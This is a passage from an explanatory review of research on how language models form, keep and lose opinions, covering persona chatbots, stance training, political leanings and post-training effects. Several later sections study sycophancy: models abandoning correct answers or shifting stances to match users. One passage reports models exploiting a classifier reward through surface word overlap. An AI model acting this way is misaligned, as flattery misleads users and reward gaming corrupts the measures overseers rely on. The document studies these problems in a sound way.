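Their work also bears on Galetzka's suggestion that the movie models overestimated the probability of frequent words such as "not". In another experiment, they found that a set of common words making up 40% of what people write in PersonaChat made up 49% of an ordinarily trained model's replies. When they instead drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities, the share was 39%. The probabilities of common words were therefore about right on average, and the excess came from favouring the most probable word at each step. The movie chatbot's beam search also favours probable words, so it may have produced too many negations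 even if the network's estimates were sound. This wouldn't explain why "not" stayed probable whichever opinion the profile contained.

### Teaching a model which side to take

PersonaChat profiles consist largely of facts such as "I have two cats", which reveal little about a person's values. *Toward Stance-based Personas for Opinionated Dialogues* (Scialom, Tekiroğlu and colleagues, 2020) built profiles from opinions instead. It used 241,882 claims from 1,580 debates on Kialo, a website where people argue for or against a thesis and one another's claims. Kialo already records whether each claim supports or opposes the one above it, so the data needed no further labelling. A profile consisted of up to five other claims by the same person.

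They first trained a small language model, T5 with 60 million weights, to predict whether a person's reply to a claim would support or oppose it. The F-score was 40.8 when the model was given only the claim and 64.8 when it was also given the person's profile. The task comes close to testing opinion alone, because both possible answers concern the same claim.

However, the F-score also rose from 44.5 to 57.1 for people with no claims in the training data, whose opinions the model could not read. This gain is about half the overall gain, so training with profiles must have helped in some way besides revealing what a particular person thinks. The gain was 23 to 26 points for people with profiles, which suggests that the opinions themselves also helped.

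Stances on Kialo are an imperfect record of people's attitudes. People may add an argument because it is missing from the debate, whether or not they find it convincing. One person in the paper's examples had written 37 claims on one side of a debate about Judaism and 18 on the other.

Scialom and colleagues also trained T5 to write replies. Three people rated 50 examples from 1 to 5 for relevance to the profile. The average was 1.60 for a model without profiles, 2.20 for the best model with them and 2.60 for the real human replies. These ratings can't detect replies with the wrong sentiment, because an argument against something the person supports is just as relevant to their profile as an argument for it.

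In a small demonstration, the researchers gave the model different profiles and asked it to respond to a claim about universal basic income. The model replied in favour when given an artist's or a doctor's profile, and against when given a free-market liberal's. However, the researchers changed a label for the reply's stance along with the profile, so the label may have determined which side the model took.

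Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, trained a chatbot to control its stance towards the user's last message. They wanted it not to agree with offensive messages, but to agree with ordinary ones as before. They left the weights of DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, unchanged and instead trained prefixes, short lists of numbers that go before the input and steer the output. One prefix made the replies less offensive. Another was combined with the user's message to generate a further prefix, which controlled whether the reply agreed with that message.

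The training examples came from 2,000 Reddit threads with labels for offensiveness and stance. For offensive messages, an extra loss pushed the prefix for agreeing away from the prefix for not agreeing:

L_s = max(m − d, 0)²

where d is the distance between the two prefixes and m, set to 0.8, is the distance at which the push stops. A similar loss separated the prefixes for offensive and inoffensive messages.

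The training had a modest effect. An automatic stance classifier gave replies to offensive messages an average support score of 0.253 before training and 0.225 after. The score for denial rose from 0.261 to 0.292, and the score for asking a question rose from 0.135 to 0.202. The support score for replies to inoffensive messages stayed at 0.262, as intended.

Three simpler methods raised support for offensive messages to between 0.315 and 0.324. One of them used a separate classifier to decide which messages were offensive. The classifier was right 78.7% of the time, and its mistakes carried over into the replies. Training a model to change its tone can also change its stance by accident. The prefix meant only to make replies less offensive also made them more agreeable, raising support for inoffensive messages from 0.262 to 0.403.

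This study measured stance separately from topic, but it didn't test whether a speaker keeps an opinion. The model only had to avoid siding with offensive messages, which it could do by asking a question. A chatbot with a profile has to support some things and oppose others, and remember which are which.

### Using a classifier of opinions as a reward

Galetzka's own follow-up targeted the fault in the movie chatbot. It began with 844 replies that agreed with a fact or opinion in the speaker's profile. Some came from the automatic sentiment labels, after a manual check, and the rest from crowd workers. A program then produced contradictions by changing the profile. For example, if a reply praised Bruce Willis, the program could change "I like Bruce Willis" to "I don't like Bruce Willis". Many of the opinion examples therefore contradicted the profile only in attitude. Neutral examples brought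 the total to 3,683 labelled statements, 2,254 of them about opinions.

Galetzka trained RoBERTa to classify these statements. It classified 84.6% of the test set correctly (87% of the agreements, 84% of the contradictions and 82% of the neutral statements). These figures combine facts and opinions. In a separate check on 50 conversations between people, the classifier recognised 85% of the correctly used facts but only 76% of the correctly expressed opinions. It mistook 10% of the correct facts and 20% of the correct opinions for contradictions. Galetzka judged the classifier too inaccurate to measure a chatbot's consistency, but tried using such a classifier as a reward in training.

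In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply and receives a score for it. Training then makes replies with higher scores more likely. One advantage is that the model learns from its own mistakes instead of only from other people's sentences. Leaving out two weighting constants, the consistency reward for a reply r was

R = (1/n) Σ P_entail(c, r) − (1/n) Σ P_contr(c, r)

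The sums run over the n facts and opinions c in the profile. P_entail is the classifier's probability that the reply agrees with c, and P_contr is its probability that the reply contradicts c. Any probability below 0.5 counts as 0.

When Galetzka trained a GPT-2 movie model on this reward alone, the reward rose from about 0.1 to about 0.3, with very large swings. Later replies seemed to contain fewer contradictions, but Galetzka did not count them. The classifier's data included replies that were wrong only in sentiment, but Galetzka did not test the trained chatbot for such errors.

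A model trained only for consistency can write strange text, so Galetzka added rewards for fluency and for avoiding repeated words. With all three rewards, neither consistency nor fluency improved, and the repetition score was already close to its best possible value. Raising the weight of the consistency reward from 0.4 to 0.7 or 0.8 made no clear difference. Galetzka concludes that the rewards interfered with one another so much that the movie model learned nothing.

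Sample replies from one run show that an opinion could flip within 500 training steps. The profile named Harrison Ford as the speaker's favourite actor. After 10,000 steps the model wrote that he wasn't its favourite, and 500 steps later it wrote that he was. Some of this variation comes from sampling, since the model picked each token at random from the four most probable. The dissertation lists this run under the repetition reward, but it gives all three of its printed movie runs the same label, so the label may be a mistake.

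### Why a noisy classifier limits the repair

Random classifier mistakes about opinions slow learning but would not prevent it. Suppose a correct opinion should score 1 point and a wrong one −1. If the classifier accepts 76% of correct opinions and labels 20% of them as contradictions, a correct opinion scores 0.56 points on average. If it is equally unreliable about wrong opinions, they score −0.56 on average. Correct opinions still score higher, so with enough replies the model could learn to express them more often.

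The rest of the profile adds more noise to the reward. Suppose a profile contains eight facts and opinions, and the reply expresses only one. The classifier should label the other seven as neutral, but it mislabelled about 18% of neutral statements on the test set. At that rate it would make about 1.3 false judgements per reply (7 × 0.18), compared with one judgement about the opinion actually expressed. The real number may be lower because the reward ignores probabilities below 0.5, but much of the variation in the reward probably still had nothing to do with whether the opinion was right.

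Training also does little to encourage a model that starts out badly to express opinions. If it is right half the time, its rewards and penalties cancel out, and it scores the same as if it had said nothing about the profile. A fluency reward can then favour bland replies. When Galetzka trained a PersonaChat model on fluency alone, it answered a remark about someone's father with "that is cool . do you have any hobbies ?"

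More training can't correct the classifier's systematic errors. If the classifier tends to accept replies because they contain certain words from the profile, the model can get a higher reward by using those words, even when the opinion is wrong. Galetzka found that models exploited the rewards in this way. The classifier's test accuracy does little to prevent this, because it is measured on replies that people wrote, while training moves the model towards whatever replies the classifier overrates.

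The experiment had other problems besides noise. Each reply received a single score at the end, which didn't show which word was responsible for it. Galetzka also changed only GPT-2's output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a score for each token. Adjusting this layer could make "not" less common in general, but it probably couldn't teach the network to find the right sentence in the profile. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using rewards in general. Developers of large assistants have since made preference training, which also rewards better replies, a standard method.

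### Positive and negative profiles in newer models

Later models can follow a profile in their instructions without special training on profiles, but they still sometimes contradict it. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, tested whether this depends on how positive the profile is. They sorted PersonaChat's profile sentences with a sentiment classifier and combined them into wholly positive, wholly negative and mixed profiles. Four open models from 2024 then generated roughly 58,000 conversations, each between two speakers with such profiles. A natural language inference classifier compared the replies with the profiles, and the table shows the percentage of cases it labelled as contradictions.

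| Model | Ordinary profiles | Both positive | Both negative | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 10.6 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 |

All four models contradicted positive profiles least. Jun and Lee conclude that the models overemphasise negative profiles, mentioning them more often and getting them wrong more often. But three of the four models contradicted ordinary profiles at least as much as negative ones, so negativity can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller test, people also rated conversations with positive profiles most consistent, at 2.51 out of 3, compared with 2.40 for negative profiles and 2.36 for ordinary ones.

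The study doesn't show how often the models reversed an opinion, because it counts contradictions of every kind. Its negative sentences also don't all express negative attitudes. "I'm too short" is a complaint about oneself, and "I don't eat green eggs" is mainly a fact about diet. Many negative sentences presumably contain a negation, which could confuse the model that writes the conversation or the classifier that checks it. Having people check a sample of the contradictions would help tell these possibilities apart.

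The last column suggests another source of error. If each speaker's contradictions depended only on that speaker's own profile, conversations between a positive and a negative speaker should fall roughly halfway between the two matched pairings. In all four models they contain more contradictions than that, and in Ministral more than either matched pairing. Negative profiles come up more often and so have more weight in the average, which may explain part of the excess but can't explain Ministral's result. Each model wrote both sides of the conversation from a single prompt containing both profiles, so it may sometimes have given one speaker the other's opinions. It may also have made the speakers agree when their profiles called for disagreement. To fix the problems they found, Jun and Lee propose writing one turn at a time, placing the more positive sentences later in the profile and telling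 the model to pay attention to the negative and neutral ones.

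## Where the opinions of current language models come from

The movie chatbots had profiles to follow, but people usually ask today's assistants for an opinion without supplying a profile, so the answer has to come from training. Developers of several open models publish the base model as well as the finished assistant. Comparing the two is the closest available large-scale test of what a model learns from text prediction alone.

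Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict chosen replies to users' requests. These replies mostly sound like one helpful speaker. Developers next apply preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Some then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Many authors and no fixed speaker

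Even a perfect text predictor would reproduce the disagreements among the authors of its training text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. If c is the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the speaker's state, including beliefs and goals, then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

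In effect, the model picks a speaker who fits the conversation and writes what that speaker would write. A short description fits many people, so two runs with the same description can produce speakers with opposite opinions. Kang and colleagues say this is "not a model error".

This makes it hard to interpret a common kind of test. Suppose 70% of the speakers who fit a conversation like a film, and each of them always gives the same answer. Two separate conversations will then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. But they will also agree 58% of the time if every speaker tosses a weighted coin whenever the question comes up. Asking twice in the same conversation separates the two cases, since the consistent speakers will always repeat themselves and the coin-tossers will still agree only 58% of the time.

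Kang and colleagues found that base models given a sample of someone's dialogue predicted that person's next utterance better than assistants did. The sample apparently helped to identify the speaker. However, they say that base models can lose track of a speaker's state over long contexts, so not knowing who is speaking can't explain every inconsistency. They measured how closely the models matched human dialogue and did not test whether the simulated speakers kept their opinions.

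In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, an assistant's attitudes belong mainly to this character, and a base model has no equivalent character to ask.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found some support for this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person reflections, written to fit one set of values, to about 10% of the pretraining documents and trained models with the ordinary prediction loss. After identical post-training, models that had seen the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while models that had seen them only near the end, or not at all, ranked learning and creativity highest. The benefits of the reflections shrank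 when the post-training replies didn't match the persona they expressed.

Text prediction can therefore help shape a model's values if the text contains a consistent speaker. The pretraining wasn't quite language-only, though, because a special marker before each reflection signaled the start of this speaker's text.

A base model can lean one way politically even though it imitates many different speakers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, asked models about 239 policy statements and collected 2,160 answers per statement by varying the wording and instructions and sampling repeatedly. They scored each model's stance on eight policy issues from −1 to 1, where a score near 0 means that the model didn't consistently take one side. The base version of OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, leaned in the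 same direction as the post-trained versions, but more weakly. The base version's leaning was not statistically significant on two of the eight issues.

The training documents leaned the same way as the models. Across the eight issues, the stances in OLMo 3's main pretraining data had a correlation of 0.92 with those of the base model, and the average over seven pairs of models and datasets was 0.88. These correlations are weaker evidence about the effect of particular data than they seem. The four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so any of them would have predicted a model's stances about equally well. Ceron and colleagues attribute base models' weak leanings to their difficulty in following instructions, but a mixture of speakers who disagree would also produce weak average leanings.

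### Which stage changes the opinions?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked opinions during post-training. They define a model's value on a topic T as

v(T) = E[(p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose)]

where E is the average over questions about the topic and the model's replies to them. They asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics and generated five replies to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

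This definition measures a model's leaning but not its stability. A value of (0.5, 0, 0.5) could come from a model that answers the same question differently each time, or from one that always takes the supporting side on half the questions and the opposing side on the rest.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the values quickly. Bhatia and colleagues trained a Llama 3 base model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, the probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive reply by 0.15. The datasets differed in the same way, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca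 were supportive.

The model picked up a political leaning just by predicting replies that mostly shared it, even though neither dataset was designed to teach political opinions and the training used no opinion labels. This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the 2020 argument, that a model trained only to predict text can't learn which opinion to express.

Preference optimization on two widely used datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which seems to understate some of them. On climate change, SimPO raised the probability of support by 0.27, PPO by 0.20 and DPO by 0.01. On abortion, none of the three methods raised it by more than 0.11.

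The researchers suspected that the preference data contained little information about opinions, since the better and worse replies usually took the same stance and differed in style or length. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer either the supporting or the opposing replies. When the supporting reply was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. When the opposing reply was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards that stance. The standard preference data seem to have had the same weakness as the movie chatbot's random distractors, which rarely tested opinion.

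### Training on a mixture of opinions

Real training data usually contain both sides of an issue. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the balance directly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. The agreement score of a trained model is

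A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the model's answers that match each group's majority. A model that simply reproduced a 70% mixture would score 0.7.

The researchers trained three base models in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and some continued with DPO, with GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers), or with both. On reworded versions of the training questions, every method exaggerated the imbalance, so that a 70% majority in the data became a larger majority in the answers, whereas an ideal text predictor would have kept it at 70%. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of counting only each model's most probable answer.

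The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the training data did not cover, the models still leaned towards the majority group, but less strongly. This lean levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

Some training methods removed an opinion more easily than others. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of the two sides, every version agreed equally with both. DPO on an even mixture changed the versions little, and those with extreme preferences needed data in which the opposing side had a clear majority. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture.

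Models with similar final scores also differed in how easily their answers changed. Liu and colleagues tried several interventions on models trained in two stages. One intervention during use, which they call "override", changed 2% of answers in models that favoured Republicans after both stages, 10% in models that had moved from neutral to Republican, and 58% in models that were balanced after both stages. A balanced score may therefore mean that a model has no firm opinions, not that it is firmly committed to neutrality.

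### Why neutral answers complicate the scores

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. They showed the models posts by politicians and asked for the model's position in five ways, such as whether it agreed with the post or viewed the post's position favourably. The model could answer "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". The table gives the agreement among these answers, first for all answers and then without "neutral" and "not sure".

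| Model | Version | Agreement, all answers (%) | Agreement, support or oppose only (%) | Neutral answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 56.9 | 70.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 73.9 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 60.8 | 67.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 49.5 | 68.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 56.5 | 63.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 54.2 | 70.3 | 16.2 |

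When all answers are counted, instruction tuning seems to have made Llama more consistent and Gemma much less consistent. But tuning hardly changed Gemma's agreement when the researchers excluded neutral and uncertain answers. The tuned Gemma switched more often between taking a side and declining to take one, but it contradicted itself about as often as the untuned version. Qwen's overall agreement fell slightly after tuning, even though it contradicted itself less.

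A single consistency score can hide whether a model contradicts itself or is sometimes neutral. Suppose a model answers "support" 60% of the time and "neutral" 40% of the time. Two of its answers will match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A second model that splits its answers 60 to 40 between "support" and "oppose" gets the same score, although only the second model contradicts itself. Excluding neutral answers raises the first model's score to 100% and leaves the second's at 52%.

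Leaving out neutral answers keeps only the cases in which the model took a side, so a model that refuses to discuss anything difficult could look very consistent on the remaining answers. If neutral answers are counted, a model that always answers "neutral" is perfectly consistent, yet it might have a settled middle position, no opinion, or an instruction to avoid politics. A useful report would give separate rates for direct contradictions, neutral answers and refusals, and test whether the model still answers "neutral" when asked to choose a side.

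The tuned Gemma model's stance also varied with how it was asked to respond. Osman and colleagues took 2,000 cases from the model, and in 73% of them at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. They also had the model write a reply to each post and a comment on it. In the cases where the multiple-choice answers agreed, the reply and the comment both matched their stance only 49% of the time.

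Two people examined 30 cases in which the methods disagreed. They found 22 replies that took a side weakly or with qualifications, and only three mistakes by the model that labelled the stances. Some posts were also too vague to support or oppose. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from forcing hedged answers into a few categories.

The problem affects newer models too. Osman and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 posts from Russia's ruling party and 100 from the opposition. It consistently supported 4 of the ruling party's posts and opposed 17, while it consistently supported 42 of the opposition's posts and opposed 2. The model clearly favored the opposition, but on the other 135 posts it didn't take the same side often enough to count as consistent.

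### Rewording, longer answers and concrete choices

A model's opinions can also depend on how much it writes. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five base models and their post-trained versions everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of one's hospitality. In short answers, the models chose an action, and the researchers inferred which of 301 values they favoured. In long answers, the models gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important.

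The values inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long answers, and very weakly in base models. Post-training modestly strengthened the correlation. Long answers with different numbers of arguments were also inconsistent with one another, particularly on wider social questions.

These results may exaggerate how unstable the models' values are. The long-answer test only works if the model follows the instruction to put its most important arguments first, which base models have not learned to do reliably. Even a model with stable values might begin with the argument that is easiest to explain. The low correlations show that answers in one format poorly predict answers in the other, but not which format better reflects the model's values, if either does.

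Large models' opinions are fairly but not completely stable when only the wording of a question changes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three wordings of each political question. Every model, including GPT-5, reversed its stance at least once. Reversals were rare on some issues, but on others five models changed sides. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the same majority stance on every issue, which suggests that a leaning can persist from one generation of a company's models to the next.

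A model's average position over hundreds of parliamentary motions can be stable even if many of its individual opinions are not. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that rewording sometimes flipped smaller models' votes on motions, but that their broader political positions remained similar.

Current models also rank values differently when a question becomes concrete. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared a standard values questionnaire with scenarios in which two values conflicted, such as security and personal freedom. On a six-point scale adjusted for each model's average, tradition scored 0.78 higher in the scenarios and rose in all ten models, while conformity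 scored 0.99 lower and fell in nine. The shift was similar across models, so it probably reflects the difference between the two tests more than random variation in their answers.

The same models readily argued for an assigned side. In 93 of 100 pairings of ten models with ten values, support for the value was highest when the model had to argue for it, lower when it had no assigned side, and lowest when it had to argue against it. A model that plays a role can still have a stable attitude, provided it returns to its earlier answers afterwards.

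### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, undermines stable attitudes because the model's opinion then depends on who is asking. Researchers often attribute it to preference optimization, since people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models.

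In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs and then asks which of two positions the model supports. The table shows how often the model chose the user's side. A model that ignores the user's description should do so about 50% of the time if the questions are balanced.

| Model | Base (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference optimization (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
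| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from this and two other tests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning account for most of the sycophancy. The evidence on opinions is more mixed. OLMo's score rose by 8 points during supervised fine-tuning and by nearly 14 points afterwards. However, most of the later increase came after preference optimization, during reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so human preferences don't obviously explain it.

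The base models' scores of about 71% may come from continuing the user's voice rather than from sycophancy in the usual sense. A base model has no fixed speaker, so when a text begins with someone's political beliefs and continues with a political question, the most likely continuation may be that person's own answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, tested the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions that it answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran the model with and without the user's opinion and copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other. If copying a part restored the correct answer, that part had helped to cause the mistake.

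The user's opinion affected the model's state at the end of the prompt from about layer 12 onward, several layers before the model selected an answer. A small number of attention heads, components that move information between tokens, carried the opinion. On questions chosen because the model had given in to the user, replacing the output of four of these heads reduced the rate of wrong agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

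Seven of the ten most important opinion heads were the same in the base model, so the mechanism partly existed before post-training, which strengthened it. The ten strongest opinion heads in the assistant had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. Post-training barely changed the heads that selected the answer.

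To make this comparison, Chen and colleagues had to replace "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)". They point out that a model learns from post-training that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. A base model can repeat a stated opinion, but it has no fixed role from which to disagree. The experiments covered only factual questions, so opinions about films or politics could work differently.

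### Giving in during a conversation

A model can change its answer either because the user's claim has a strong effect or because the model barely preferred its original answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these possibilities in 13 versions of open models. Their measures are

gap₀ = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

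push = gap₀ − gap₁

where p₀ is the model's probability before it sees the suggestion, and gap₁ is the same difference afterwards. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 2. It will switch. An assistant with a gap of 4 and a push of 3 will keep its answer, although the suggestion moved it more. Simply counting changed answers would make the assistant look less suggestible.

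Every base model gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. This makes sense for a text predictor, since a professor's statement is often a good clue to what comes next. But the base models largely kept an answer they had already given when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. They could therefore stick to an answer within a conversation, as a mixture of consistent speakers would. Every post-trained version changed its answer more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally certain.

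When the user named an alternative, most of the post-trained models abandoned answers they had strongly preferred about as often as answers they had barely preferred, although psychologists expect strong attitudes to resist change. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence.

Yang and colleagues got a different result when they challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. Their base models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 59 to 78% of cases, compared with 43 to 68% for the final models. They used free-form answers and increasingly elaborate rebuttals, including justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection. Base models may keep their answers when the user simply disagrees but change them when given an argument that sounds convincing. Some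 may also have had trouble with the conversation format.

Larger and newer assistants also change their stated opinions over several turns. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes five-turn conversations between ten models and simulated users who argued for particular positions. In 44% of 300 sampled conversations, the model's first reply did not match the user's position but its last reply did. When asked directly for their opinion, models typically said at first that they had none, then gradually moved towards the user's side. The most common changes were from neutral to agreement with the claim under discussion (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63). The similar numbers suggest that the users' positions mattered more than any general tendency to agree with claims.

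*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. Some of these changes could be reasonable responses to new arguments. To check, one could give the model equally long conversations containing only insistence or irrelevant material and see whether its beliefs shift as much.

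Models do not simply adopt whatever position they encounter in a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes discussions between models in which each model rated its own stance from 1 to 5 after every turn. When no sides were assigned, different models settled at different ratings and didn't become steadily more extreme. When sides were assigned, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whether they had to support or oppose the topic. The assigned position may have faded and the model's usual leaning returned, or long discussions may make these models more cautious. Testing topics on which a model normally takes a clear side could distinguish these explanations, because the model would move back towards that side if its usual leaning returned and towards neutrality if it became more cautious.

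## Whether attitude training changes wording, tone or the attitude itself

A model trained to write "I love *Pulp Fiction*" may have learned a sentence, a cheerful tone or a liking for the film. Any of these would produce the same answer to a question about the film. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by training models on one kind of remark and testing them on others, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They used beliefs about oneself instead of opinions of films because clinical psychology has a detailed theory of what those beliefs affect.

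The theory is Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's rules for living, immediate thoughts and ways of coping, as well as what they notice and how they explain events. Suppose a model learns only the immediate thoughts of someone who believes this. Wu and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes:

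- If the model has only associated certain words with certain situations, its answers about coping or memory should change in no particular direction.
- If it has picked up a negative tone, all negative beliefs should become more likely, including "I am worthless" and "I am unlovable".
- If it has acquired the belief, its answers about coping and memory should move towards "incapable" in particular.

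### Ten models and six beliefs

The researchers used three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and their opposites (worthy, lovable and capable). For each belief, GPT-4o wrote short first-person reactions to the same everyday situations, such as a late bus. Someone who feels incapable might think they can't even manage a timetable, while someone who feels unlovable might think nobody will miss them. This produced about 343 reactions per belief, at most 1.2% of which contained words that name a belief.

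Wu and colleagues used ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, and trained a separate adapter for each model and belief. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model. All ten models were already assistants, so the study did not test language-only pretraining. But they trained each adapter only on replies for one belief, using the ordinary prediction loss without labels or rewards. Whatever the adapters learned about the belief came from predicting text with a consistent point of view.

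Clinicians wrote the test, a questionnaire with 96 situations. Each situation comes with a question and six replies, one for each belief. The model doesn't write an answer. Its choice is the reply r with the highest average log probability per token, given the situation and question c:

score(r) = (1/|r|) Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Dividing by the number of tokens |r| keeps short replies from having an advantage. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

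The main results cover five kinds of question that the training replies did not address: descriptions of oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time, depending on the model. The rate rose in all ten models and for all five kinds of question, which would not be expected if the models had only learned to associate words.

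The training also changed more than tone. When a model chose a reply with the same tone as the trained belief, that reply expressed the trained belief 46 to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the model had learned only to be negative or positive. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. These were also the two negative beliefs that the clinicians confused most often.

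### How much of the change was tone?

Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the effect. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations did not reproduce it, although this training made the models choose "worthy" more often. Overlap between the questionnaire and the training text explained little of the effect. None of the questionnaire's 576 replies appeared word for word in the training data, and even the one-third of questions worded least like that data showed a shift of 15 points, compared with 39 for the one-third worded most like it.

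To measure the role of tone, the researchers computed how much training changed the weight of each reply relative to the other five. Their best simple description of the changes was approximately

change in log weight = 0.18 V + 0.36 B + 0.17 D

V is 1 if the reply has the same tone as the trained belief and −1 if it has the opposite tone. B is 1 if the reply expresses the trained belief and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the reply expresses the direct opposite, such as "capable" after training on "incapable", and 0 otherwise.

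Wu and colleagues point out that the coefficient for belief is twice the one for tone. However, the tone variable, V, differs by 2 between a negative and a positive reply, so a matching tone also adds 0.36 and, by this measure, mattered as much as belief. Tone alone explained 30% of the variation in the changes, and all three terms together explained 42%.

The third term is an effect of subject matter. Training on "incapable" also made "capable" replies more likely than other positive replies, as if the models had learned to bring up competence, whether positively or negatively. This is the kind of confusion that the 2020 argument describes, but it was fairly small. The log-odds of an "incapable" reply over a "capable" one still rose by 0.55 (0.36 + 0.36 − 0.17), which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If the models had learned only what to talk about, those odds would not have changed.

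In three models, Wu and colleagues reduced the adapters to what all six had in common plus the average difference between the positive and negative ones. These reduced adapters contained tone but no particular belief. They moved choices towards the trained belief by 7 to 9 points, compared with 18 to 23 for the complete adapters. By this estimate, tone accounted for roughly 35 to 50% of the shift.

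### Describing the belief in the prompt

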